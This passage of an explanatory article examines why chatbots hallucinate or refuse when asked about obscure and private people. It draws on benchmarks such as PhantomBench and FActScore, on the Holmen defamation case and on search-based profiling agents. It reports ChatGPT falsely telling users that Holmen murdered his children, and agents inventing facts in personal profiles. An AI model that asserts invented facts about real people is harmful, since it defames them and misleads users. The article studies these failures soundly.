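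Another test used entities that have both a common name and a rare alias. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used the alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying all of the model's activity at the end of the name from the common-name question to the alias question recovered nearly the whole gain. Copying only the published "known" feature recovered none of it, so the useful information was elsewhere in that activity.

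Familiarity may instead be spread over many features. Che and Li tried a broader direction, much like Brzezinka's, and got different results in different models. Copying the direction's value reproduced 89% of the refusal difference in Llama 3.1 8B but only 27% in Gemma 2. Removing the direction eliminated 7% of the difference in Llama and 61% in Gemma. Other parts of a model may compensate for an edit, so a small effect doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Che and Li also mention a replication in Qwen by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

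These experiments show that models carry information about whether a name is familiar, and that researchers can use it to make a model refuse or invent an answer. They don't establish how much ordinary refusals depend on that information. Che and Li did not test Haiku, but the interventions on Haiku also needed unusually strong settings, so the four-step account is better read as a partial explanation.

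### Made-up concepts in PhantomBench

If models reliably refused by default, they would decline questions about things nobody has written about. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 made-up concepts. The benchmark leaves out people, so it is only indirect evidence of how models answer questions about obscure people.

About 37,000 of the concepts are technical terms. Jung and Gonen made these by blending parts of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and swapping the blends into real terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The rest are names of events, works and places, which they made by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer expression from the same category, such as "Wagner". They searched for every result in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any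 that appeared there. A few of the remaining concepts may still exist outside that collection.

The four kinds of prompt were questions about whether the concept exists, what it means, when it originated and where it is from. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination, which is slightly harsh for the first kind, where the hallucination is just a "yes". The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for a sample of about 1,000 made-up names.

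| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |

Across the full benchmark, six widely used models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about meaning but 16.2% of questions about existence. A question such as "Where did it take place?" assumes there was an event. Someone who asks where Edda Marwick studied may therefore be more likely to get a made-up answer than someone who asks whether a piano tuner of that name exists.

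The difference is largest in the reasoning models. GPT-OSS rarely said that a made-up name existed, but it often supplied a place for one, possibly because the existence question prompts the model to reason about whether the person exists, while the other questions presuppose it. Jung and Gonen leave the cause open. They cite earlier work in which training for reasoning weakened abstention, but the amount of reasoning doesn't seem to be the problem, since GPT-OSS hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. However, that comparison covers only replies that reached a final answer, and at higher settings the model often ran out of space first.

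Reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, did worst on all four prompts, and the models differ in many other ways. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B invented a place for 36.2% of the names, compared with 3.7% for the related 8B model.

The type of fact also seems to matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a model placed an invented star, Bolo-03459, in the constellation Scorpius. The paper hypothesizes that models learn a general rule for some relations, such as a star and its constellation, and that this rule gives a plausible answer even for a subject they have never seen. Because the model can produce an answer easily, its gap in knowledge would be harder to detect.

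The models that declined most often in PhantomBench hallucinated less, but they also tended to decline more questions about real, common things. For obscure people, real but rare concepts are a more relevant comparison. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, abstention on made-up concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. A model that invents a meaning for a made-up term is therefore more likely to invent one for a rare term.

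Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals to answer and found that 17% included false information about a related concept. A chatbot could likewise say it has no record of Marwick and then misdescribe a real piano workshop in Hull.

### When the fact is stored but another answer wins

A model can also fail in the opposite way, giving a wrong answer even though it contains the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (weights) and later five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. They used 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity.

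What decides the first token of an answer is the margin between the model's score for the right token and its score for the strongest rival:

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

Suppose training on the local newspaper's profile of Marwick raised the model's score for "Hull" to 11.2. If "Leeds" gets 12.0, the margin is −0.8 and the model's first choice is Leeds. A reader would see the same wrong answer from a model that had never been trained on the profile.

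To find such traces, Ruscio and Thompson examined each model's middle layers, where the calculation is still unfinished. They counted the right answer as readable if it scored better there than other answers of the same type, such as other towns. They read the scores in three ways. With a probe trained for the purpose, the right answer was readable in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

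Common words have an advantage. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favored the wrong token over the right one. This built-in preference was related to how often tokens appear in ordinary text, but removing the component associated with frequency corrected the first token in only 2% to 5% of failures. The main problem was that the right answer had too little support of its own. When the researchers raised that support to the level typical of successful answers, 83% to 92% of first tokens became correct.

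This does not cure hallucination, because the edit requires knowing the right answer. The edit also fixed only the beginning of the answer, and a model that starts with the right token can still continue with the wrong name. Between 31% and 38% of the complete answers were correct.

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model answers correctly. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 pairs in which the same question succeeded with one set of instructions and formatting and failed with another. Copying the model's internal activity from the successful version into the later layers of the failing one recovered the answer's first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Activity copied from a different question recovered it in at most 12%. This helps explain why recall depended so much on phrasing in Staufer's test. It also means that a wrong answer or a refusal about Marwick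 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about her.

### Refusing because of a rule

A model may internally distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones and still never decline to answer, because nothing in its later training links unfamiliarity to declining. Brzezinka compared the largest model tested from each of four families, using 240 real Polish people and cities and 80 invented ones. In all four models, a probe given one real name and one invented name would rank the real one as more familiar 86% to 93% of the time. Yet Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM did not decline once in 1,600 answers each. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar division between models that often answer "unknown" and models that always write a confident biography. Scoring that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, gives developers little reason to change this.

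Gemma-4 was the only one of Brzezinka's four models that ever declined to answer. It declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Better knowledge of cities doesn't explain the gap, since Gemma-4 was mostly right about just 13 of the 149 real people and cities it did answer about. Brzezinka therefore interprets the refusals as a policy of caution about biographies that operates in addition to the familiarity signal.

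Companies also publish rules about personal information. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, required them to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people even if it is available online. For example, a model could give a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy and access to information among the many values that the model should weigh, and leaves more to judgement. Both approaches depend on context, so a model may disclose a private person's job or home town in one case and withhold it in another.

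Such rules can make two chatbots disagree even if they run on the same model. Suppose the model has learned that Marwick is a piano tuner. One company forbids its chatbot to give any personal details about private individuals, and another forbids only addresses and telephone numbers. When a user asks what Marwick does for a living, the first chatbot declines and the second answers correctly. If the first chatbot says "I have no information about her", the user will think the model doesn't know. Rephrasing the question might help a model recall a fact it had missed, but it should not change the answer if the rule works as intended.

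A filter outside the model can have the same effect. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop at the name and show an error message. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Several other names caused the same error, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false and damaging claims about both men.

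This kind of filter matches a string of letters, so it blocks answers about everyone with that name, whether or not the model knows anything about them. Reporters found that the blocked names caused no errors when they used OpenAI's models through its developer interface, which did not apply the filter.

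## Biographies of less and less famous people: how accuracy falls

Chatbots make more errors about less famous people. Min, Krishna and colleagues measured this in *FActScore* (2023) by giving three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each of 183 names. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both OpenAI models, answered from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web.

The researchers drew the names evenly from five bands of fame and four regions of the world. A person's band depended on how often Wikipedia mentions them or how often people view their page, whichever number was larger. The lowest band covered numbers below 100 and the highest began at 100,000.

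### How FActScore grades a biography

A biography can be right about someone's job and wrong about their education, so a single verdict of true or false would say little. Min and colleagues therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. InstructGPT made a first split and people corrected it. Freelance fact-checkers then compared every fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of one biography $y$ is

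$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of all facts in } y}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the biographies it agreed to write.

One published example, a sentence about the singer and actress Ylona Garcia, lists three television shows she has appeared in and contains eight atomic facts.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
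| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters *ASAP* are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

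The two irrelevant facts matter only if she was in those shows, but they still count towards the total, so the sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%. If the model had stopped after *ASAP*, it would have scored 4 out of 4.

Declining to answer raises the score too. Suppose a model writes three biographies that score 90%, 60% and 15%. Its FActScore is 55%. If it declines to write the third, its FActScore rises to 75%, although it knows no more than before. Min and colleagues acknowledge both effects and recommend publishing the share of refusals and the number of facts alongside the score. Their own results for the two models without search look like this:

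| Percentage | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Not supported | 43.2 | 27.5 |
| Irrelevant | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Declined to answer | 0.5 | 14.2 |
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points on FActScore, which measures the percentage of stated facts that are supported and leaves out refusals. Counting refusals as zero cuts this lead by about half, to 7.7 points.

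ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous, and the other two systems' scores fell in the same way. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since all three systems are from 2022 or early 2023.

Some facts that Wikipedia doesn't support are true. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about people in the two lowest bands and confirmed three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. If 10% of all the unsupported facts were true, the score of 16% would rise to about 24%. Thirty facts is a small sample, but even if a quarter of the unsupported facts were true, the score would reach 37%, less than half the score for the most famous people.

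Accuracy also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with facts that training text often repeats, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to others. For example, a chatbot might correctly introduce Edda Marwick as a piano tuner and then get most of her career wrong. Tests that ask one short question at a time miss these later errors.

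The researchers built an automatic version of the score and used it on biographies of 500 other people. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but it declined less often (12% against 16%) and wrote more facts per biography (61 against 37). At 60% precision, for example, GPT-4 would write about 24 unsupported facts per biography and ChatGPT about 15. All twelve models tested scored well below biographies written by people.

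### Counting the documents behind an answer

FActScore doesn't show why accuracy is lower for less famous people. Questions about them might simply be harder, for example. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, looked for the cause in the training text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

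Researchers counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in open collections of training text, then tested models trained on those collections. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000.

The counts of relevant documents overstate how many contain the answer. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only about three that state the fact.

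When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the subject. So concert programmes that mention Marwick but leave out the birthplace probably won't help a model recall it.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. The questions about rare facts were therefore not harder in themselves.

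They also ran an experiment to see whether the documents cause the accuracy:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text called C4.
2. They picked 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every relevant document for those questions. This removed about 30% of C4.
3. They trained a second model on what was left and compared the two on the chosen questions.

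Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed. It barely changed on questions for which only a few had been removed, because the first model had already done badly on those. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the second model also had 30% less training overall, which alone could have lowered accuracy, most visibly on questions the first model usually got right. A third model trained without a random 30% of the text would have separated the two effects.

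Would a larger model solve the problem? On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy followed a simple rule:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on these questions, though in their introduction they give $10^{15}$. The lower figure is over 5,000 times BLOOM's size, and the higher one is over 5 million times.

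I would not put much weight on either number. The line fits the tested models very well, but the largest is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that only size changes.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more training text would help much. Collecting five times as much usually brought small gains, and different collections tend to cover the same facts. Across five collections, the numbers of documents covering each fact had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one company's training text is therefore probably rare in another's, so switching chatbots may not get a user a better answer about an obscure person.

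Each of these questions had at least one relevant document, so the failures here come on top of those that the singleton bound covers.

### What larger models have changed

Newer commercial models do much better on rare subjects, but still worse than on famous ones. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) studied things rather than people. They asked GPT-5 and two small open models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then graded the answers with an updated version of the automatic FActScore.

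They divided each kind of subject into three tiers, each of which receives a third of all page views. Since a few pages attract most readers, the top tier of rivers contains just 81 of about 41,000. The bottom tier contains nearly all the rest, including fairly well-known subjects such as the River Yare in England. The table shows the percentage of facts in English answers that the subject's own Wikipedia page supported.

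| Subject | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, top tier | 58 | 61 | 74 |
| Rivers, bottom tier | 25 | 27 | 50 |
| Disasters, top tier | 72 | 74 | 88 |
| Disasters, bottom tier | 43 | 42 | 63 |
| Cars, top tier | 53 | 58 | 77 |
| Cars, bottom tier | 32 | 35 | 63 |

GPT-5 was more accurate about little-known cars than the small models were about the best-known ones. Even so, its score dropped by 14 to 25 points between the top and bottom tiers.

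The size of this drop depends on the evidence used for checking. When the checker was also given other Wikipedia pages found by a search, GPT-5's drop shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. It's hard to say which figures are better, because a single page may omit true facts about a rare subject, but the checker was a small Llama model and extra passages can mislead it. Every model scored lower on the bottom tier with either kind of evidence.

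GPT-5 may also be more selective about which facts it includes. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' answers with those in Wikidata. For the bottom tier, they could compare 420 lengths from GPT-5, 496 from Llama and 507 from Qwen. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 99 km, against 223 km for Llama and 256 km for Qwen. The smaller error probably reflects better knowledge, but omitting the least certain lengths would also have reduced it.

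The language of the question also affected accuracy. GPT-5 scored 55% to 67% overall in English and 38% to 42% in Chinese. Some of this gap comes from the grading, because the automatic checker scored translated biographies about 8 points lower than human judges had, and Chinese Wikipedia offers less evidence. But people who ask about the same obscure person in different languages may well get answers of different quality.

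Larger models do not always recall more. In Staufer's test of 200 people, the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters recalled 18.7% of facts about the lesser-known half, while the 8-billion version recalled 22.4%. A 24-billion model from the French company Mistral recalled 6.9%, and nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Mistral's 7-billion model recalled 13.5%, and nothing about 23 of them. Staufer suspects that the developers had filtered the larger model's training text or removed duplicates from it.

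Tests made of short questions show more clearly whether a model knows less or guesses more. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) covers many fields of knowledge, so its results are not specific to people. At its launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but their "hallucination rates" were 64% and 81%. These rates are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so the results for all questions work out roughly as follows:

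| Percentage of all questions | Grok 4 | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 39 |
| Wrong | 39 | 49 |
| Declined or only partly right | 22 | 12 |

The two models scored the same on this measure of knowledge, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Only three models scored above zero on the benchmark's main index, which penalises wrong answers.

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B had lower accuracy but also low hallucination rates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had higher accuracy but guessed often. If this pattern holds for questions about people, Haiku is more likely than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to decline a question about Marwick instead of inventing an answer.

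A later release date doesn't guarantee better recall either. *SimpleQA Verified* is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which o4-mini guessed far more than GPT-5-mini. Models must answer without tools. When the set appeared in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### When the wrong answer is the less famous person

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* provides evidence against the simple rule that a model substitutes a famous person whenever it can't recall an obscure one. Its test of scientists has 2,925 questions, each of which describes a scientist in terms that broadly fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, saying that the person did not formulate the theory of special relativity rules out Albert Einstein but not Enrico Fermi. The models were given only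 the two names and the description, and they could not search the web.

Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They also made fewer when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1% of the scientists. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, the error rate was 5.1% in these cases and 10.9% in the others. A model has more information about a famous scientist, presumably including the fact that rules the scientist out.

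Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. The researchers also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model answered both questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning effort gave both facts correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

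It is unclear how often models have a fact but fail to use it when writing ordinary biographies. That is because the scientist test forces a choice between two names, while a model writing a biography can decline or make up details that are true of nobody.

### People outside Wikipedia

Even the "very rare" people in FActScore have Wikipedia pages. Other tests also exclude obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues left out very short Wikipedia articles, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that reflect the interests of many users, and Wikipedia had to support every answer. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of what models assume when a text lacks the information they need, used public figures and collected no personal data from private individuals.

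These choices are reasonable, because researchers need a reliable record to check answers against, and building one for private people means collecting personal data about them. But the choices leave no accuracy figure for someone like Marwick.

Extending the FActScore curve downwards would not show how accurate chatbots are about private people. Accuracy might keep falling below the lowest band, or the model might decline to answer because the name is unfamiliar, and so make fewer false statements. The comparison between Andrej Karpathy and Michael Batkin suggests that a model could make more false statements about a person with a few mentions online than about a person with none. An average for private people could hide both the errors and the refusals.

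Staufer's WikiMem method is one way to probe what a model has learned about an individual. It ranks the true value, such as a person's birthplace, against 100 false ones by the probability the model assigns to sentences such as "Edda Marwick was born in Hull". It measures this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more probable sentences.

Raw probabilities would be misleading, because an English-sounding name makes any large English town a plausible birthplace. The method therefore also tries scrambled versions of the name, such as "Edda Warmick". With the settings Staufer used, the score for a town $v$ simplifies to

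$$s(v) = \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}(\text{scrambled names}, v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\text{real name}, v)$$

where the bar means an average. A high score means that the real name makes the town more likely than similar names do. Suppose the results for two towns are these (the numbers are invented):

| Town | NLL, scrambled names | NLL, real name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 21.5 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Hull | 23.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 |

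The sentence is more probable with York than with Hull, but York is nearly as probable for people with similar names. Hull has the higher score, which suggests that the model has learned something specifically about Marwick. If Hull also scores higher than the other 99 towns, that wording counts as a success under this method.

WikiMem has sentences for 243 kinds of personal fact, including spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. The published test covers only five of these kinds, and all the people in it are in Wikidata. It uses only English sentences and open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

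Applying this method to a private person raises further difficulties. Someone has to supply the true fact first, so the method can confirm that a model has learned Marwick's birthplace but cannot find the false things a chatbot says about her. It also requires the model's probabilities. Staufer argues that outsiders can reconstruct these even for closed models, but did not test this.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The model may rank Hull first after the correction but still write "York" in a conversation, because York remains the more probable continuation. It may also decline to answer. Measuring what users see would require asking chatbots about private people who agree to take part and can correct the replies. Staufer lists studies with people outside Wikidata and tests of commercial models as future work.

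## Arve Hjalmar Holmen: answers from memory and answers with web search

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role, and accuracy tests leave out people like him. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The reply falsely said that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder a third. It also said that the bodies were in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim and that Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

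None of this happened. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a digital rights organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf stating that nobody has ever accused him of a crime (noyb, 2025). But some details in the reply were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was roughly right.

### What is known about the case and what is inferred

The murder story seems to have stopped once ChatGPT began to search the web for people. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement published on the day of the complaint, says so directly, but the complaint itself says only that a new model with web search might be less likely to repeat the story. OpenAI responded publicly that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. None of these accounts describes a test that separates the effect of search from the effect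 of a new model.

Search may not have removed every error. DLN News (2025) reports that a couple of later queries about Holmen's name produced other hallucinations, though not the false murder story. It doesn't say what the errors were or whether ChatGPT had searched before answering.

Holmen had also complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a template answer. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it for certain prompts.

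noyb also argues that the false data "may still remain part of the LLM's dataset". This is an inference, since noyb has not seen the model's weights or training text. It reasons that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, and that only retraining the whole model would be certain to remove what it had learned.

A model can write a false story that appears in no document. The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai probably didn't come from documents that stated them, and the murder story about Holmen may not have either. Search changes the model's input but not its weights. Without search, the same model could still produce a false biography of Holmen, so the worry is reasonable even if no stored record of the murders exists.

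The true details are also hard to interpret. The model might have learned something about Holmen, or it could have guessed Trondheim from his Norwegian name, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Staufer's comparison with scrambled names could help distinguish between these explanations.

Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and had received several different false stories, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb accepted that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. It also checked newspaper archives to see whether he had been confused with another person, but found no explanation, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025).

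The complaint relies on the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It asks Norway's data protection authority to do three things:

- order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- restrict the use of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine

noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to handle the case, and argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly did sales work and had no real control over the model. But noyb's own record of the case names Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority in an entry dated 30 June 2025. The Cross-Border Data Forum explains that OpenAI's Irish company triggered the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which one national authority takes the lead on a company's cases across Europe. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint,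 the record still listed the case as pending and showed no entry after June 2025.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose the website of Edda Marwick's workshop is the only page about her, and it says that she was born in Hull. A chatbot with search has to get through seven steps to use it:

1. The system decides whether to search. If her name seems familiar to the model, it may answer from memory and never look.
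2. The model writes a query. "Edda Marwick piano tuner Hull" would work well, but a user who asks "Who is Edda Marwick?" has given it only the name.
3. A search engine ranks the pages in its index. The workshop's site may not be in the index, or it may come below pages about other people called Marwick.
4. The system chooses which pages to open, usually from titles and short extracts. An extract that shows only opening hours may not look worth opening.
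5. The model reads the pages, sometimes in shortened form, and the shortening may drop the sentence about Hull.
6. The model writes the answer. It may add details from memory that the page doesn't contain.
7. The system attaches links. A link to the workshop's site may appear next to a claim that the site does not make.

Any of the first four steps can cause a retrieval gap, in which no page about the right person reaches the model. In the later steps, the model has the page but can still lose its facts or mix them with others. A failure at one step matters less for a famous person, because dozens of other pages repeat the same facts.

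*Profiling for Pennies* describes a system of this kind in detail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built IcebergExplorer, an agent that searches repeatedly and compiles a profile of a person from public pages. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own next actions.) They built it to measure how much a stranger could find out. It starts with a name and an employer or university. A language model then scores the extract of each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and the agent opens the page only if

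$$e_r + e_n + e_v \ge \phi$$

where $e_r$, $e_n$ and $e_v$ are the three scores and $\phi$ is a fixed threshold. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 15. (These numbers are invented.) The extract with Marwick's opening hours might get 3 for relevance, 6 for novelty and 4 for value. The total is 13, so the agent never opens the one page that could answer the question.

When the agent does open a page, it extracts the relevant passages and checks again that they concern the right person. It then adds, updates or deletes facts in the profile and uses the result to write new queries. If the profile shows that someone studied computer science, the next query might include GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This helps with the second step because the agent can take words for its next search from each page, but it helps much less if the first round finds nothing.

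### Four combinations of memory and search

Whether a model remembers a fact and whether a search finds it are separate matters, so there are four cases. Here are the answers to expect if someone asks where Marwick was born:

| | Search finds a page with the answer | Search finds no such page |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the fact | "Hull", with a link | "Hull" from memory, or a wrong town from an irrelevant page |
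| The model doesn't remember it | "Hull", with a link | Ideally "I don't know", but possibly a guess or a town from an irrelevant page |

With search off, a chatbot answers only from the model's memory, so turning search on can change the answer even though the model is the same. A false answer or a refusal can become a correct answer if the search finds a fact missing from the model's memory. Misleading search results can also turn a correct answer from memory into a false one.

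*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 study that introduced PopQA, provides data on all four cases, though its numbers are now out of date. GPT-3 answered about 14,000 questions once from memory and once with the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia. It was right both times on 24% of questions, only from memory on 10%, only with the paragraph on 17%, and neither time on 49%. Search therefore raised accuracy from 34% to 41%.

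The study also reports how often the paragraph contained the answer in each of these groups. Among questions that GPT-3 got right both times, for instance, 17% of paragraphs lacked the answer, which is about 4.1% of all questions. Among those that it got right only from memory, 86% lacked it, or 8.6% of all questions. So when GPT-3 could answer from memory but the paragraph was no use, it stayed right in 4.1 cases out of 12.7, or 32%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

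| Combination | Share of questions | Right with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory, answer in paragraph | 21% | 93% |
| Right from memory, answer not in paragraph | 13% | 32% |
| Wrong from memory, answer in paragraph | 20% | 74% |
| Wrong from memory, answer not in paragraph | 46% | 4% |

When search returned an unhelpful paragraph, GPT-3 got about two-thirds of the questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without it. Search could therefore lower its accuracy on popular subjects, where it already answered many questions correctly from memory. This risk was smaller on obscure subjects, because GPT-3 alone answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters, did better than that with search.

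A search method that compares meanings did better overall, but one that matches words did better for the least popular subjects, presumably because a rare name is a good string to match.

The researchers also tried searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions the same way. Private people have no page views, so a chatbot could not easily apply this rule to them, but the rule would at least lead to a search every time.

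Current products can open several pages and search again, so a single bad result probably harms their answers less than it harmed GPT-3's. The last row is more worrying for someone like Marwick. Almost half the questions fell in that row, even though every subject in PopQA has a Wikidata entry. The share would presumably be higher for people with little information available about them.

### How accurate search-assisted profiles are

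Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary chatbots on the same task, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are fairly old by the standards of late 2025 or early 2026. People checked every fact and counted it as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person.

 

| Model | Declined, no search | Declined, with search | Facts correct, no search | Facts correct, with search |
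|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |

Without search, none of the four gave any correct facts. GPT-4o improved greatly with search, and reached 92.4% in a mode that combined search with longer reasoning. The other three improved very little. Perplexity, a product built around search, got 53.2% of its facts right. Accuracy with web search varied widely, but the comparison doesn't show whether the models or their search tools caused the difference.

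Search also ended the refusals. Qwen3 Coder declined 97% of requests without search and none with it, but about 92% of the facts it gave with search were wrong. Privacy rules may explain some of the original refusals. Refusals can also depend on the mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined every request in its "deep research" mode but none when it used search and reasoning.

IcebergExplorer found far more than the chatbots or the human experts:

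| Searcher | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile with 96 claims at 93% accuracy contains about seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 version contains about 21. The experts found much less information but made no mistakes.

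The GPT-4.1 results also hint at where the errors arise. Over 99% of the web addresses the agent collected worked and concerned the right person, yet a fifth of its facts were wrong. Most of those errors must therefore have arisen after the agent had found a suitable page. The error rate doesn't exactly measure how often an answer departs from the page it cites, because a page can itself be wrong, and some of the "facts" were conclusions the agent drew from several sources, so no single page states them.

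Chen and colleagues chose 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference because such researchers have plenty of reliable public information. That makes them a worst case for privacy but close to a best case for accuracy. The agent also had the name of each person's employer. For Holmen or Marwick, it would have fewer pages to find and might not have an employer's name to help identify which person the user meant.

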